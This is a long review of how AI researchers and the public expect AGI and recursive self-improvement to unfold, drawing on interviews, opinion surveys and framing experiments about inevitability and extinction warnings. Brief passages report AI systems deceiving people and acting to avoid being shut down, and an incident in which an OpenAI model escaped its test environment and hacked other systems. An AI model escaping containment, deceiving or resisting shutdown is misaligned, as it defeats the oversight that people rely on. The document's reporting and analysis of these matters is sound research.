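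Academics described universities as less receptive. A PhD student said that someone who raises such ideas at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", but that the ideas circulate freely in Silicon Valley. A professor said that academics expect one another to be critical, and that anyone who isn't may seem uninformed. A lab researcher said that academics could lose their funding for talking about an intelligence explosion, but this is a view from industry, not an academic's own experience.

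The division was not complete, since one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work and the researcher who expected gradual change worked at a frontier lab. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, had earlier found that AI safety researchers answered differently from both academics and engineers, so opinions differ by more than employer.

Participants also thought that location mattered. A professor at a Chinese university said that people on the social network Weibo considered an intelligence explosion impossible or many years away, and that Chinese AI companies simply wanted to use AI "to make some money". Several people with experience of Germany and Britain reported similar scepticism there. Field and colleagues call these comparisons speculative because they had little data.

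The 2026 workshop is some evidence against the claim about China. Its organisers included employees of the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent, and Tencent and Meta sponsored it. Companies that only want to sell applications might still support research on self-improving software, since it could make their products better. But by the spring of 2026, interest in recursive self-improvement clearly extended beyond Silicon Valley.

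### Four explanations of the split

People at frontier labs may expect faster progress because they have seen more progress, because their colleagues persuaded them, because people who already expect it are more likely to join, or because their employers profit from the expectation. Researchers could look for the patterns each explanation predicts, though none would be conclusive.

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right | What else could produce the same result |
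|---|---|---|
| Direct experience | Staff with access to unreleased models expect faster progress than colleagues without it | Managers may give enthusiasts better access |
| Persuasion | New employees' opinions move towards those of their own team | The whole team may be seeing the same results |
| Selection | New employees expected fast progress before they applied | Friends at the lab may have persuaded them earlier |
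| Commercial interest | Expectations fall after people leave and sell their shares | People who lose faith may be more likely to leave |

A former lab employee stated the first explanation most clearly. He said people inside the labs remember the objections of two and four years ago, and "they just turned out to be false". But Transformer reports that some employees say they have little more access to the newest models than academics do, so a company could compare their views with those of staff who have more access. If experience is the main cause, academics should also become less sceptical as they use stronger public models. The surge of papers on recursive self-improvement in late 2026 is consistent with that, but it could equally be a fashion.

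When lab leaders encourage regular discussions of AGI, colleagues have many chances to persuade one another. According to one lab researcher, even colleagues who did not believe in AGI took part. At universities, social pressure can instead discourage belief in AGI, as a student who fears ridicule may keep quiet or adopt the department's view. A study that looked only at labs would miss this pressure.

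Selection could produce a large difference in beliefs between frontier labs and other workplaces even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 new researchers expect an intelligence explosion, and that 30 per cent of them join frontier labs, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. The labs would gain 90 believers and 70 others, so believers would make up 56 per cent of their recruits, compared with 25 per cent of the 840 researchers who went elsewhere. These figures are invented, but several lab employees told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for the labs.

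More sceptical participants pointed out that labs depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Transformer quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said the company set "a much, much lower bar" for publishing claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides. That difference could distort what outsiders read without changing what employees privately believe. The interviews were anonymous, which gave participants less reason to promote their companies, although those who own shares may have convinced themselves of the exaggerated claims. The four former lab employees had mixed views on the path to automated research, but four people are too few to show whether views change when the financial interest ends.

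The explanations can also reinforce one another. A lab might attract believers, whose conversations make the newest results seem more significant, while owning shares in the lab gives them a financial reason to be optimistic. To separate these effects, researchers would need to question the same people before they join a lab, a year or two afterwards and after they leave, along with applicants who narrowly missed being hired.

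### Research incentives and a ready-made story

Commercial incentives also affect universities. Thais (2024) argues in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that researchers help create the exaggerated expectations of AI that they also suffer from. A team tests its system in tidy laboratory conditions, reports a high benchmark score, and describes the result as "reasoning" or "understanding", although the test may measure something narrower. Investors want quick returns, so the team has a reason to stress how new and fast its work is and say less about its limits. Journalists repeat the description, and their stories, along with science fiction, shape what later researchers imagine they are building.

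Thais gives examples of several steps. Private investment in AI was 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013, and many leading academics receive money from technology companies. The Chinese company Baidu cheated on a well-known image-recognition test to advertise a better result. Hassabis compared DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero to a chess-playing alien. These examples show that the incentives exist and that some people respond to them, but not how much of the expectation of AGI the incentives explain.

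Thais calls the expectation that AGI will arrive soon perhaps the most widespread belief about AI that lacks a scientific basis. This judgement relies on a strict definition of hype, which covers any claim about AI that neither experiments nor established theory support. Experiments cannot show what an unbuilt system will do, so even a careful forecast of AGI could count as hype. Some of Thais's evidence is also out of date, since the paper treats reports of reasoning in language models as largely unfounded and was written before AI produced new proofs in mathematics.

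Donoho (2023), a statistician at Stanford University, argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* that so many people saw the AI progress of 2022 and 2023 as the approach of a singularity because Kurzweil and Yudkowsky had "prepared the way" by discussing the idea in public for years. The explanation was already available when ChatGPT surprised people. Many intellectuals may have had private doubts, but they had not spread a rival account nearly as widely, and Donoho thinks it would have been less gripping anyway.

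Donoho's own explanation is that researchers in some fields can now build on each other's work with little friction. Machine learning researchers share their data and code and compete on public leaderboards. Anyone can rerun a new method within minutes and try to improve on it, so good ideas spread almost at once. Outsiders see the resulting stream of advances and suppose that some mysterious power has emerged inside a few companies, which welcome the attention.

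The claim about the ready-made story is plausible. Donoho does not test it, but researchers could by tracing which earlier writers people cited when they first described ChatGPT as a step towards the singularity. The rival explanation has had mixed success since. Donoho expected that companies would be unable to keep scaling up their models as before, and that open research would narrow the gap with them. The best openly available models are now only some months behind, but the leading companies are still ahead even though they share far less of their work.

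Donoho rejects talk of an "AI Singularity", but he still says that science has reached a "reproducibility singularity". He borrows Kurzweil's test for a singularity, which is the moment when the time between major innovations falls to zero.

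## What the public expects: opinion surveys

In an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults, most expected companies to build AI that surpasses people, but most did not want them to build it under present conditions. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the survey.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the pollster Bryson Gillette, gives the two definitions that respondents read. Expert-level AI pursues complex goals on its own and performs as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks. Superhuman AI far exceeds the best human performance at virtually every cognitive task. These two categories are close to what researchers call AGI and superintelligence. The table combines the report's figures with those in FLI's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

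| Opinion | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody will develop it | 75% | 67% |
| Something will prevent it | 15% | 23% |
| Nobody should develop it, at least until it is safe and controllable | 56% | 64% |
| Nobody should ever develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Companies should develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |

Because 67 per cent of respondents expect superhuman AI and 64 per cent oppose developing it under current conditions, at least 31 per cent must do both. The minimum overlap for expert-level AI is also 31 per cent. The totals do not show whether any of the 30 per cent who would never allow superhuman AI expect it to arrive, because none of them need be among the 67 per cent who do.

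Bryson Gillette writes of "the perceived inevitability of development", which is stronger than the answers justify, because people can expect companies to build superhuman AI without thinking it inevitable. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* also says that the public sees AI's expansion as "all but inevitable", but the Ipsos poll it describes was about AI products and services, not superintelligence. To measure belief in inevitability, a pollster would have to ask what would happen if governments agreed to prevent the technology.

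About half of FLI's respondents (49 per cent) expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. The description of superhuman AI included a short version of the argument for an intelligence explosion. According to the description, many researchers think the step up from expert-level AI could take months or even weeks, because the systems could speed up their own improvement. Bryson Gillette reported that few respondents expected it to happen that quickly. Many people evidently expect superintelligence without accepting the best-known argument that it will arrive suddenly.

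The survey's descriptions may have raised some of these figures by naming large companies that were working on the technology, which makes its arrival sound more likely. Bryson Gillette also reports that people who know more about AI are more likely to expect superhuman AI. Among high scorers on a knowledge test, 77 per cent expected it, compared with 54 per cent of low scorers. But the test covered what AI can already do, and its correct answers included deceiving people and acting to avoid being shut down. People who think AI is very capable would tend to score well on such items and also expect more from AI later. Among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, only 59 per cent expected superhuman AI, a smaller share than in the whole sample.

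### How many people want AI slowed or stopped

Pollsters with no campaign to promote also find that most people think AI is moving too fast. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports figures of 64 and 8 per cent from a late-September AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults. The "too slowly" figures may differ because Pew offered "not sure", which 16 per cent chose, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds. YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents thought AI was advancing too quickly.

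People who think AI is developing too fast do not necessarily want to stop it. In the FLI survey, 64 per cent supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, while 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least 37 per cent must have supported both policies, although a company could not follow both at the same time. People can accept several policies when asked about each one separately, so their answers do not show which they would choose.

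Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave Americans four options. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

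People seem to remain cautious about AI even when reminded of foreign competition. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters chose a careful approach that manages the risks over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

Some advocacy polls use questions that are hard to disagree with. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from a group that campaigns for AI regulation, reports that voters want the most powerful systems built only if people can shut them down and keep them under control. Few people would support building a system that nobody could shut down, so the result reveals little about how much delay or expense voters would accept. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards is more informative because it mentions a drawback. In that poll, 86 per cent of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent standards even if this slowed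 development.

### Expected benefits and harms

Pew asked what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years. Forty per cent of Americans expected a negative effect, 16 per cent a positive one and 31 per cent an equal mixture. Fewer expected a negative effect on their own lives (31 per cent), and more expected a positive one (23 per cent).

*Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a pollster's post for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports a more even split than Pew's, with 42 per cent of voters thinking AI would be more helpful in the future and 39 per cent more harmful. Registered voters differ somewhat from the whole population, but the difference in answer options probably matters more. Pew offered an equal mixture as an answer, and 31 per cent chose it. Without that option, many of them would have had to pick a side, and they might have leaned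 towards benefits.

Opinion also differs between countries. An article in Social Europe describes a 2026 survey by the pollster Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries. Half of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35 per cent in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41 and 45 per cent were neutral or did not know. The writer's interpretation is that opinion may differ because continental Europeans have seen fewer data centres and fewer job losses from AI. The question was about AI's present effects, so the answers do not show what Europeans expect from superintelligence.

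### Control, trust and having a say

Most people want AI to be kept under control but doubt that their government will manage it. About eight in ten US adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But in Pew's survey, 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. Trust in companies is no higher. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Gallup (2026) reports that only 27 per cent trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

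The same combination appears in Britain. For *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults in December 2025. Eighty-five per cent wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and 80 per cent distrusted the government's ability to control AI, so at least 65 per cent held both views. Stone wrote the report to help politicians build a majority for decisions on AI, so its political advice deserves more caution than the percentages.

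Stone also held five focus groups, in which some participants described having no say. A former teacher in Lancashire said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." But a policy researcher called for a more capable government, saying, "Not that we give up on rules because we've given up on government."

These remarks suggest that the weak sense of agency has a political cause. Technological determinists think no government could hold AI back, while people who distrust ministers think the current ones won't. Both groups may expect AI to advance unchecked, but only the second has a reason to vote for somebody else. The surveys cannot show how many people hold each view, because people with either view could report low confidence in the government.

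### Expecting a development and welcoming it

What the German public expects from AI is almost unrelated to what it would welcome. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 statements, chosen at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years. The statements ranged from "AI promotes innovation" to "AI considers humans as a threat". They rated how likely each development was, how risky and useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad if it happened.

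Brauner and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. The average likelihood rating was 25 among the experts and 13 among the public. The average rating of whether the developments would be good was −4 among the experts and −20 among the public, so even the experts were slightly negative about the set as a whole.

Among the public, the correlation between expecting the developments and valuing them was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. People who expected a great deal from AI rated the prospect about as negatively, on average, as those who expected little. Among experts the correlation was 0.39, so those who expected more of the developments also tended to like them more. Experts may have chosen a field whose future they already welcomed, or working in it may have made them more confident and more favourable. The survey does not distinguish between these explanations.

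The public and the experts largely agreed on which developments were more likely, with a correlation of 0.73 between their average ratings. But the public gave higher ratings than the experts to the two statements closest to fears about a singularity, "AI will destroy humanity" and "AI can no longer be controlled by humans". This doesn't necessarily mean the public thought these outcomes likely, since the experts may have thought them very unlikely within ten years.

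The experts' average ratings also varied more from statement to statement, which Brauner and colleagues take as a sign of a more nuanced view. Some of this variation is probably noise. Each participant rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so about 25 experts and 232 members of the public rated each one. Individual ratings were so scattered that chance would typically shift an expert average by about 13 points and a public average by about 4. The experts were mostly from Germany, and the team recruited them partly through its own contacts, so they may not represent the profession.

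### A small study of feelings about the singularity

Researchers have rarely asked the public about the singularity by name. In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (2025), Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues surveyed 159 Americans recruited through a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers defined the singularity as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and becomes self-improving. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I fear for future generations if the technological singularity comes to reality". They also rated AI on scales such as bad to good and dangerous to safe.

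The average participant was somewhat afraid of the singularity but slightly favourable towards AI. Those who feared the singularity more tended to be less favourable towards AI, with a correlation of −0.30. The sample was small, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.44 to −0.15.

Coelho and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which fear and other feelings about the singularity affect attitudes to AI, partly through the consequences people expect. In this model, fear has a positive total effect of 0.32, so that more fearful people like AI more. The sign can change because fear overlaps heavily with general feelings about the singularity (their correlation is −0.58), and the model compares people whose general feelings are the same. A simpler version of that comparison, using only the published correlations, gives fear an effect close to zero:

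(−0.30 + 0.57 × 0.58) / (1 − 0.58²) ≈ 0.05

The figure of 0.57 here is the correlation between general feelings and attitudes. A result that ranges from clearly negative to clearly positive depending on the method is too unreliable to support a theory about how fear works.

The study also cannot show which opinion came first, as its authors acknowledge. Dislike of today's AI could make people fear the singularity as easily as the reverse. The data provide little support for their suggestion that public resistance to further AI development may be relatively low, because more than half of the participants leaned to the political left and the questionnaire measured feelings about AI, not support for slowing it down. It also did not measure whether participants thought the singularity would happen.

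### Where the expectations come from

Using AI may shape people's expectations of it, but the effect is hard to isolate. In Stone's survey, 31 per cent of people who had used AI tools were excited about AI, compared with 11 per cent of those who had not. Use may make people more optimistic, or optimists may be more willing to try the tools. Across the American population, use has risen while opinion has become more negative. The share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026, according to Pew, though its question changed slightly. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of Americans expected more harm than good in their daily lives in March 2026, up 11 points from a year earlier. Adults under 30 are also more likely than older people to expect AI to harm society, although younger adults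 use it more.

Stone concludes from similar evidence that knowing about AI does not make people less worried. The report divides the public into six "mindsets". In three of them, more than 80 per cent of people have used AI, and the share who are concerned ranges from 27 per cent in one to 81 per cent in another. But Stone sorted people into mindsets partly by how concerned they were, so large differences in concern were bound to appear. A better test would compare the concern of users and non-users who are otherwise alike.

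Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. Singularity hypotheses are decades old, so they cannot easily explain such a rise in one year unless people suddenly began to hear more about them. News of job losses and the arrival of stronger AI are more likely causes. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected, which suggests that many people were reacting to events.

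Respondents also describe fears about work. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that he could picture self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. The Foundation for American Innovation's pollster found that economic disruption worried voters more than AI escaping human control. Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that Americans with lower incomes tended to see AI as a threat, while those with higher incomes tended to see it as a benefit.

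Fear of extinction is nevertheless widespread when pollsters ask about it. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. FLI cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 37 per cent were concerned that AI could end the human race. These figures do not show that concern doubled, because threatening survival is a weaker claim than ending the human race. Some increase would not be surprising, since the later poll followed prominent warnings about AI agents out of control. Even in that poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own.

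The evidence about film is weaker. Coelho and colleagues suggest that *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* encourage fear of AI, but they did not ask participants what they had watched. When Stone asked people to describe AI in their own words, they often spoke of brains, machines, monsters and fakes. A retiree in the Midlands called it "a God that could destroy our whole society". Such images might come from films, but they could also come from news, religion or conversation. In the FLI survey, people said they got their information about AI mainly from social media, traditional news and science communicators.

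The news can also carry singularity ideas to people who have never heard the term. Someone who reads that the head of an AI company fears losing control of self-improving systems has encountered a version of Good's argument, even if the article omits its history. Researchers who recorded only the resulting fear would attribute it to the news, although the idea began elsewhere. Because Pew surveys a standing panel, it could investigate this by asking the same people about superintelligence before and after a widely reported warning. It could then compare how answers changed among those who had heard the warning and those who had not.

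## What experiments on framing show

In a framing experiment, researchers divide participants into groups at random, give each group a different text and ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment spreads age, politics and earlier opinions roughly evenly across the groups, so a large difference in their answers must come from the texts. Simply comparing people who heard a widely reported warning about AI with people who missed it would not show what the warning did, because those who heard it may already have been more worried.

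Two groups in an experiment can give different answers by chance, and the difference is typically smaller when the groups are larger. Suppose that 45 per cent of people would sign a petition whatever they read. The shares willing to sign would typically differ by about 7 percentage points between two groups of 100, and by 1.3 points between two groups of 3,000. Messages about AI usually change answers by only a few points, so their effects are hard to distinguish from chance in small experiments.

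### Likely outcomes and certain ones

Claims that an outcome is inevitable might make people like what they expect. Kay, Jimenez and Jost tested this idea in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002). In the week before the 2000 US presidential election, they surveyed 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read one of five forecasts, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush, then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be.

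Republicans rated Bush higher when he seemed likely to win, but they did the same for Gore. Democrats showed the same pattern, although chance could plausibly explain their change of opinion about Bush. People who supported neither party hardly changed their ratings.

Readers of an election forecast also learn which candidate other people prefer, so some participants may have been following the majority. Kay and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 203 Stanford students read that their tuition fees had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of changing. Students minded a very large increase less when they thought it more likely, and found a very large decrease less attractive when they thought it less likely. The likelihood of a small change made no difference. Only about 17 students read each of the 12 versions of the text, so the size of these effects is very uncertain.

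If the same thing happens with AI, people with a lot at stake should view AGI more favourably as they come to expect it. The German survey by Brauner and colleagues partly fits this, since expecting AI developments and liking them were correlated only among experts, whose careers depend on AI.

A later study by Kay and colleagues suggests the opposite for outcomes that are likely but not certain. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) asked 76 students about lower speed limits in cities. Students who read that the limits would definitely take effect viewed them more favourably than a control group did. Those who read that officials still had to vote, but would probably approve the limits, viewed them less favourably than the control group did. Both effects came from students who drove often.

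In a second experiment, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving. If the ban was certain, they attached less importance to using a phone in the car. If there was even a small chance that officials would reject the ban, participants attached more importance to using a phone in the car than people who had read nothing about a ban. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India.

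The difference between a confident forecast and a claim of inevitability therefore matters psychologically as well as logically. People who hear that AGI has a 90 per cent chance of arriving might resist it, while those who hear that it will arrive whatever anyone decides might try to see its good side. But the students in the tuition experiment minded a large increase less when told it was 80 per cent likely, which is still far from certain. The results may differ because a ban takes away a freedom and a higher bill does not. AI could resemble either, depending on whether people expect to lose money or control over their lives. Laurin and colleagues add that some changes, such as a government decision to arrange all marriages, may be too abhorrent to rationalise even when they are certain. Human extinction is presumably another such change.

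*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies in which people rationalised a change more in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before. San Franciscans became more favourable to a ban on selling plastic water bottles. After Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers remembered having smoked less in those places than they had earlier reported. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing* gives the number of smokers as 248 and describes the third study, of 621 Americans whose attitudes to Donald Trump became more positive after his inauguration in 2017, even among those who disliked his presidency.

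Laurin did not choose the dates of these events, so other news from the same days could have affected the answers. This is less likely because attitudes to Trump also improved among people who said they had learned nothing new that changed their opinion of him.

The three lines of research lead to different predictions about AGI while companies are announcing it but have not built it.

| Research | Prediction before AGI arrives | Prediction once it arrives |
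|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | People with a stake in it like it more as it seems more likely | None |
| Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons | People resist it while they see any chance of avoiding it, and accept it if they see none | None |
| Laurin's field studies | People rationalise it somewhat | They rationalise it more, so opposition falls |

Laurin told the Association for Psychological Science, for its article *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, that polls taken before a policy starts will overestimate later opposition. If this holds for AI, today's polls may exaggerate how much resistance AGI would meet. Unlike a law, though, AGI may never have an agreed starting date, because experts disagree about what would count as AGI. People might instead adjust to particular systems, for example when their employer installs one.

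Related studies give these ideas mixed support. *Turning Restriction Into Change*, with about 110 participants, found no significant increase in resistance when an environmental initiative was compulsory, though the differences were in the expected direction. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a larger problem for cognitive dissonance theory, one of the theories behind Kay and colleagues' work. The theory predicts that people will change their attitudes to fit something they have done if they did it freely, but participants in the replication did so whether or not they had a choice. This does little to weaken Kay and colleagues' own result, which concerns outcomes that people did not choose.

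Language that sounds certain may also fail to make people feel certain. People often say that the question about AGI is when it will arrive, not if. In *Does 'When' really feel more certain than 'If'*, Sleeth-Keppler, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2019) twice failed to reproduce an earlier finding about this kind of wording, applied to climate change. In *Message reactance as a mediator of effects of alcohol and cancer risk*, more certain language strengthened readers' belief that alcohol causes cancer, but it also provoked resistance that cancelled about a fifth of the gain.

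### Warnings about extinction

Critics often argue that warnings about superintelligence distract people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. In every case, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

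The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to Hoes calling the existential risks "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper. It adds that any bias this reveals would have worked against the finding, which makes the finding more credible.

The experiments make it unlikely that worrying about one problem simply stops people from worrying about another. But parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space, so warnings about extinction could still draw their attention away from present harms. Testing that would require data on laws, news coverage and research grants.

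Concern also differs from willingness to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which of 18 messages would be most likely to make them sign a petition or contact a representative. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk did worst overall, although they ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

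The method ranks the 18 messages only against each other, so one theme would come last whether all of them made people more likely to act or none had any effect. A control group that read no message would have shown whether the warnings about extinction mobilised people a little, had no effect on them or put them off.

Each theme had three messages, so the ranking also depends heavily on how the team wrote each one. A single message about an AI therapist considerably lowered the average for mental health. The result for jobs is also uncertain because people in focus groups cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

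Trippenbach and colleagues partly attribute the poor result for existential risk to people's tendency to avoid thinking about death. This explanation is doubtful because psychologists have had trouble reproducing some of the best-known effects of reminders of death. The team also argues openly for mobilising the public to demand regulation. That does not invalidate the ranking, but they were looking for a message that works and had less reason to test whether any does.

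Events may have changed the ranking since then. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026. In the first round, warnings from the heads of AI companies did not convince conservatives that catastrophic risks were plausible. The second script replaced those warnings with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Participants found this script much more persuasive.

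This was not a randomised experiment. The second round was a few weeks later, and the script had changed in other ways too, such as by acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction. The explanation is still plausible, because a real event makes a danger less abstract. Participants in the first round supported rules such as an emergency off switch whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a warning can fail to convince people without reducing their support for the policy it is meant to promote.

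### Messages about human control

The messages closest to the question of inevitability come from the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that advises campaigners on how to present social issues. Its methods supplement, *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (May 2026), describes three survey experiments with 7,867 US adults. The institute ran them between July 2022 and March 2023, so the first participants answered before the release of ChatGPT.

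Participants read a short message for at least 30 seconds, except for the control group, who read none. Most messages concerned bias in AI. One said that society is collectively responsible for making sure AI benefits the public, another said that the government is responsible, and several described a better future that people could create together. Two explained that people choose the data, design the systems and interpret the results.

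Those two messages reduced agreement with the idea that AI doesn't need humans by 4.4 and 6.2 per cent, though only one reduction was statistically significant. Another message compared AI to an echo of society's biases and linked those biases to powerful people's interests. It produced a 6.5 per cent increase in agreement that biased generative AI causes harm. Without the link to powerful people, the echo comparison increased agreement by only 1.8 per cent.

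Some of these effects may be due to chance, because the institute tested so many messages. Across the three experiments, it compared 32 messages with control groups on at least five sets of questions, for a total of at least 160 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about eight of 160 comparisons would look significant even if no message had any effect. The supplement reports only 12 effects, which it presents as data supporting the institute's recommendations, so readers cannot tell how many other comparisons showed no significant effect.

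One set of questions measured collective efficacy, with items such as whether "we, as a society, can reduce bias in AI" and similar ones about the government and corporations. The published results include no effect on any of these answers. The messages about collective responsibility may have failed to change them, or the institute may have left the results out because they didn't support a recommendation. None of the questions measured fatalism, the belief that nothing people do will make a difference.

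*Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (August 2026), the FrameWorks Institute's advice to campaigners, goes further. It says that distinguishing AI from human intelligence "reduces fatalism and fear", and recommends against presenting AI as an unstoppable force. The evidence for the first claim comes mainly from focus groups and interviews. In its earlier brief, the institute reports that participants who thought AI might take over seemed reassured when they learned that it is not conscious.

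Such conversations can suggest ideas to test, but these had no control group, and participants may agree with a text because an interviewer has just presented it. The reassurance also rests on a mistake, because a system can escape its operators' control without being conscious. Someone who stops worrying for that reason may not have gained a stronger sense of agency, and may even see less need to act.

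### Political messages and petitions

In the largest experiment here that measured willingness to take a form of political action, some messages reduced that willingness. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). A control group read no message, and everyone else read one of three messages about AI and automation from an imaginary politician. In the optimistic message, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted job losses and promised to protect workers. The balanced message combined the two.

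Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table gives the effect of each statement in percentage points.

| Outcome | Control group | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | 64% | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Willing to sign a petition | 45% | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant effect |

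The pessimistic statement produced the largest increase in demand for intervention but had no clear effect on willingness to sign. The claim in the paper's subtitle that politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation is therefore too general. People can become more convinced that somebody should act without becoming more willing to act themselves.

One possible reason is that each imaginary politician promised to deal with the issue, which could make a petition seem unnecessary. Battiston and colleagues did not test this, but they could by giving some participants the same predictions without the promise.

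The procedure may be another reason. People who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, and four in ten made at least one mistake. The extra work may have made some of them less willing to read a petition and led others to quit. The control group had 3,304 members, while the other groups had between 2,650 and 2,773. If the groups started out equal in size, up to a fifth of those who should have read a statement are missing from the results. Random assignment makes groups comparable only if similar people stay in each of them. If those who quit were the least interested in politics, the true drop in willingness to sign could be larger than the table shows.

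Stated intentions were also a poor measure of behaviour. About 43 per cent of all participants said they intended to sign a petition, but only around 3 per cent did so when given a link at the end. The team could not match the signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment does not show whether any statement affected who signed.

The effects on opinion did not last either. When 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey a couple of months later, the groups no longer differed in the policies they wanted. Between the surveys, Trump had won the US election and the German government had collapsed, and this news could easily have outweighed a few paragraphs about AI.

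Inevitability claims could still have a lasting influence, because people may hear them from politicians, companies and colleagues for years. The control group in any experiment has heard them too, and an extra message might change little if people have already absorbed the idea.

### How to test inevitability itself

None of these AI experiments compared people who were told that AGI is inevitable with people who were told that it depends on human decisions, and the participants were members of the general public, not AI researchers. The experiments therefore do not show whether believing AGI is inevitable makes researchers want AI development to go faster. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey could not settle that question either.

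A direct test of whether describing AGI as inevitable affects readers could use three texts with the same forecast, for example that many experts expect AGI by 2040. All three would describe the same benefits and dangers, to separate the effect of inevitability from that of optimism or fear. The first would include nothing else, the second would add that AGI will arrive whatever governments and companies decide, and the third would add that an international agreement could delay it by decades. A control group would read an unrelated text of the same length. The second and third texts could quote real people who hold each view, to avoid presenting a disputed claim as fact.

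Researchers would first need to check that the texts had changed the relevant belief. They could ask each participant to estimate the chance of AGI by 2040 if governments carry on as they are, and again if all the major powers agree to stop its development. The difference between the two estimates would show how much each participant thinks such an agreement could lower that chance.

Participants would then say how desirable AGI would be and how fast companies should develop it. To measure action, the researchers could give each person five dollars, which they could keep or donate either to a group that wants to slow AI development or to one that wants to speed it up. If the inevitability text made people like AGI more, that would suggest they rationalise what they cannot avoid. If they liked it no better but gave less to the group that wants a slowdown, resignation would be a better explanation.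 Larger donations to that group would suggest resistance.

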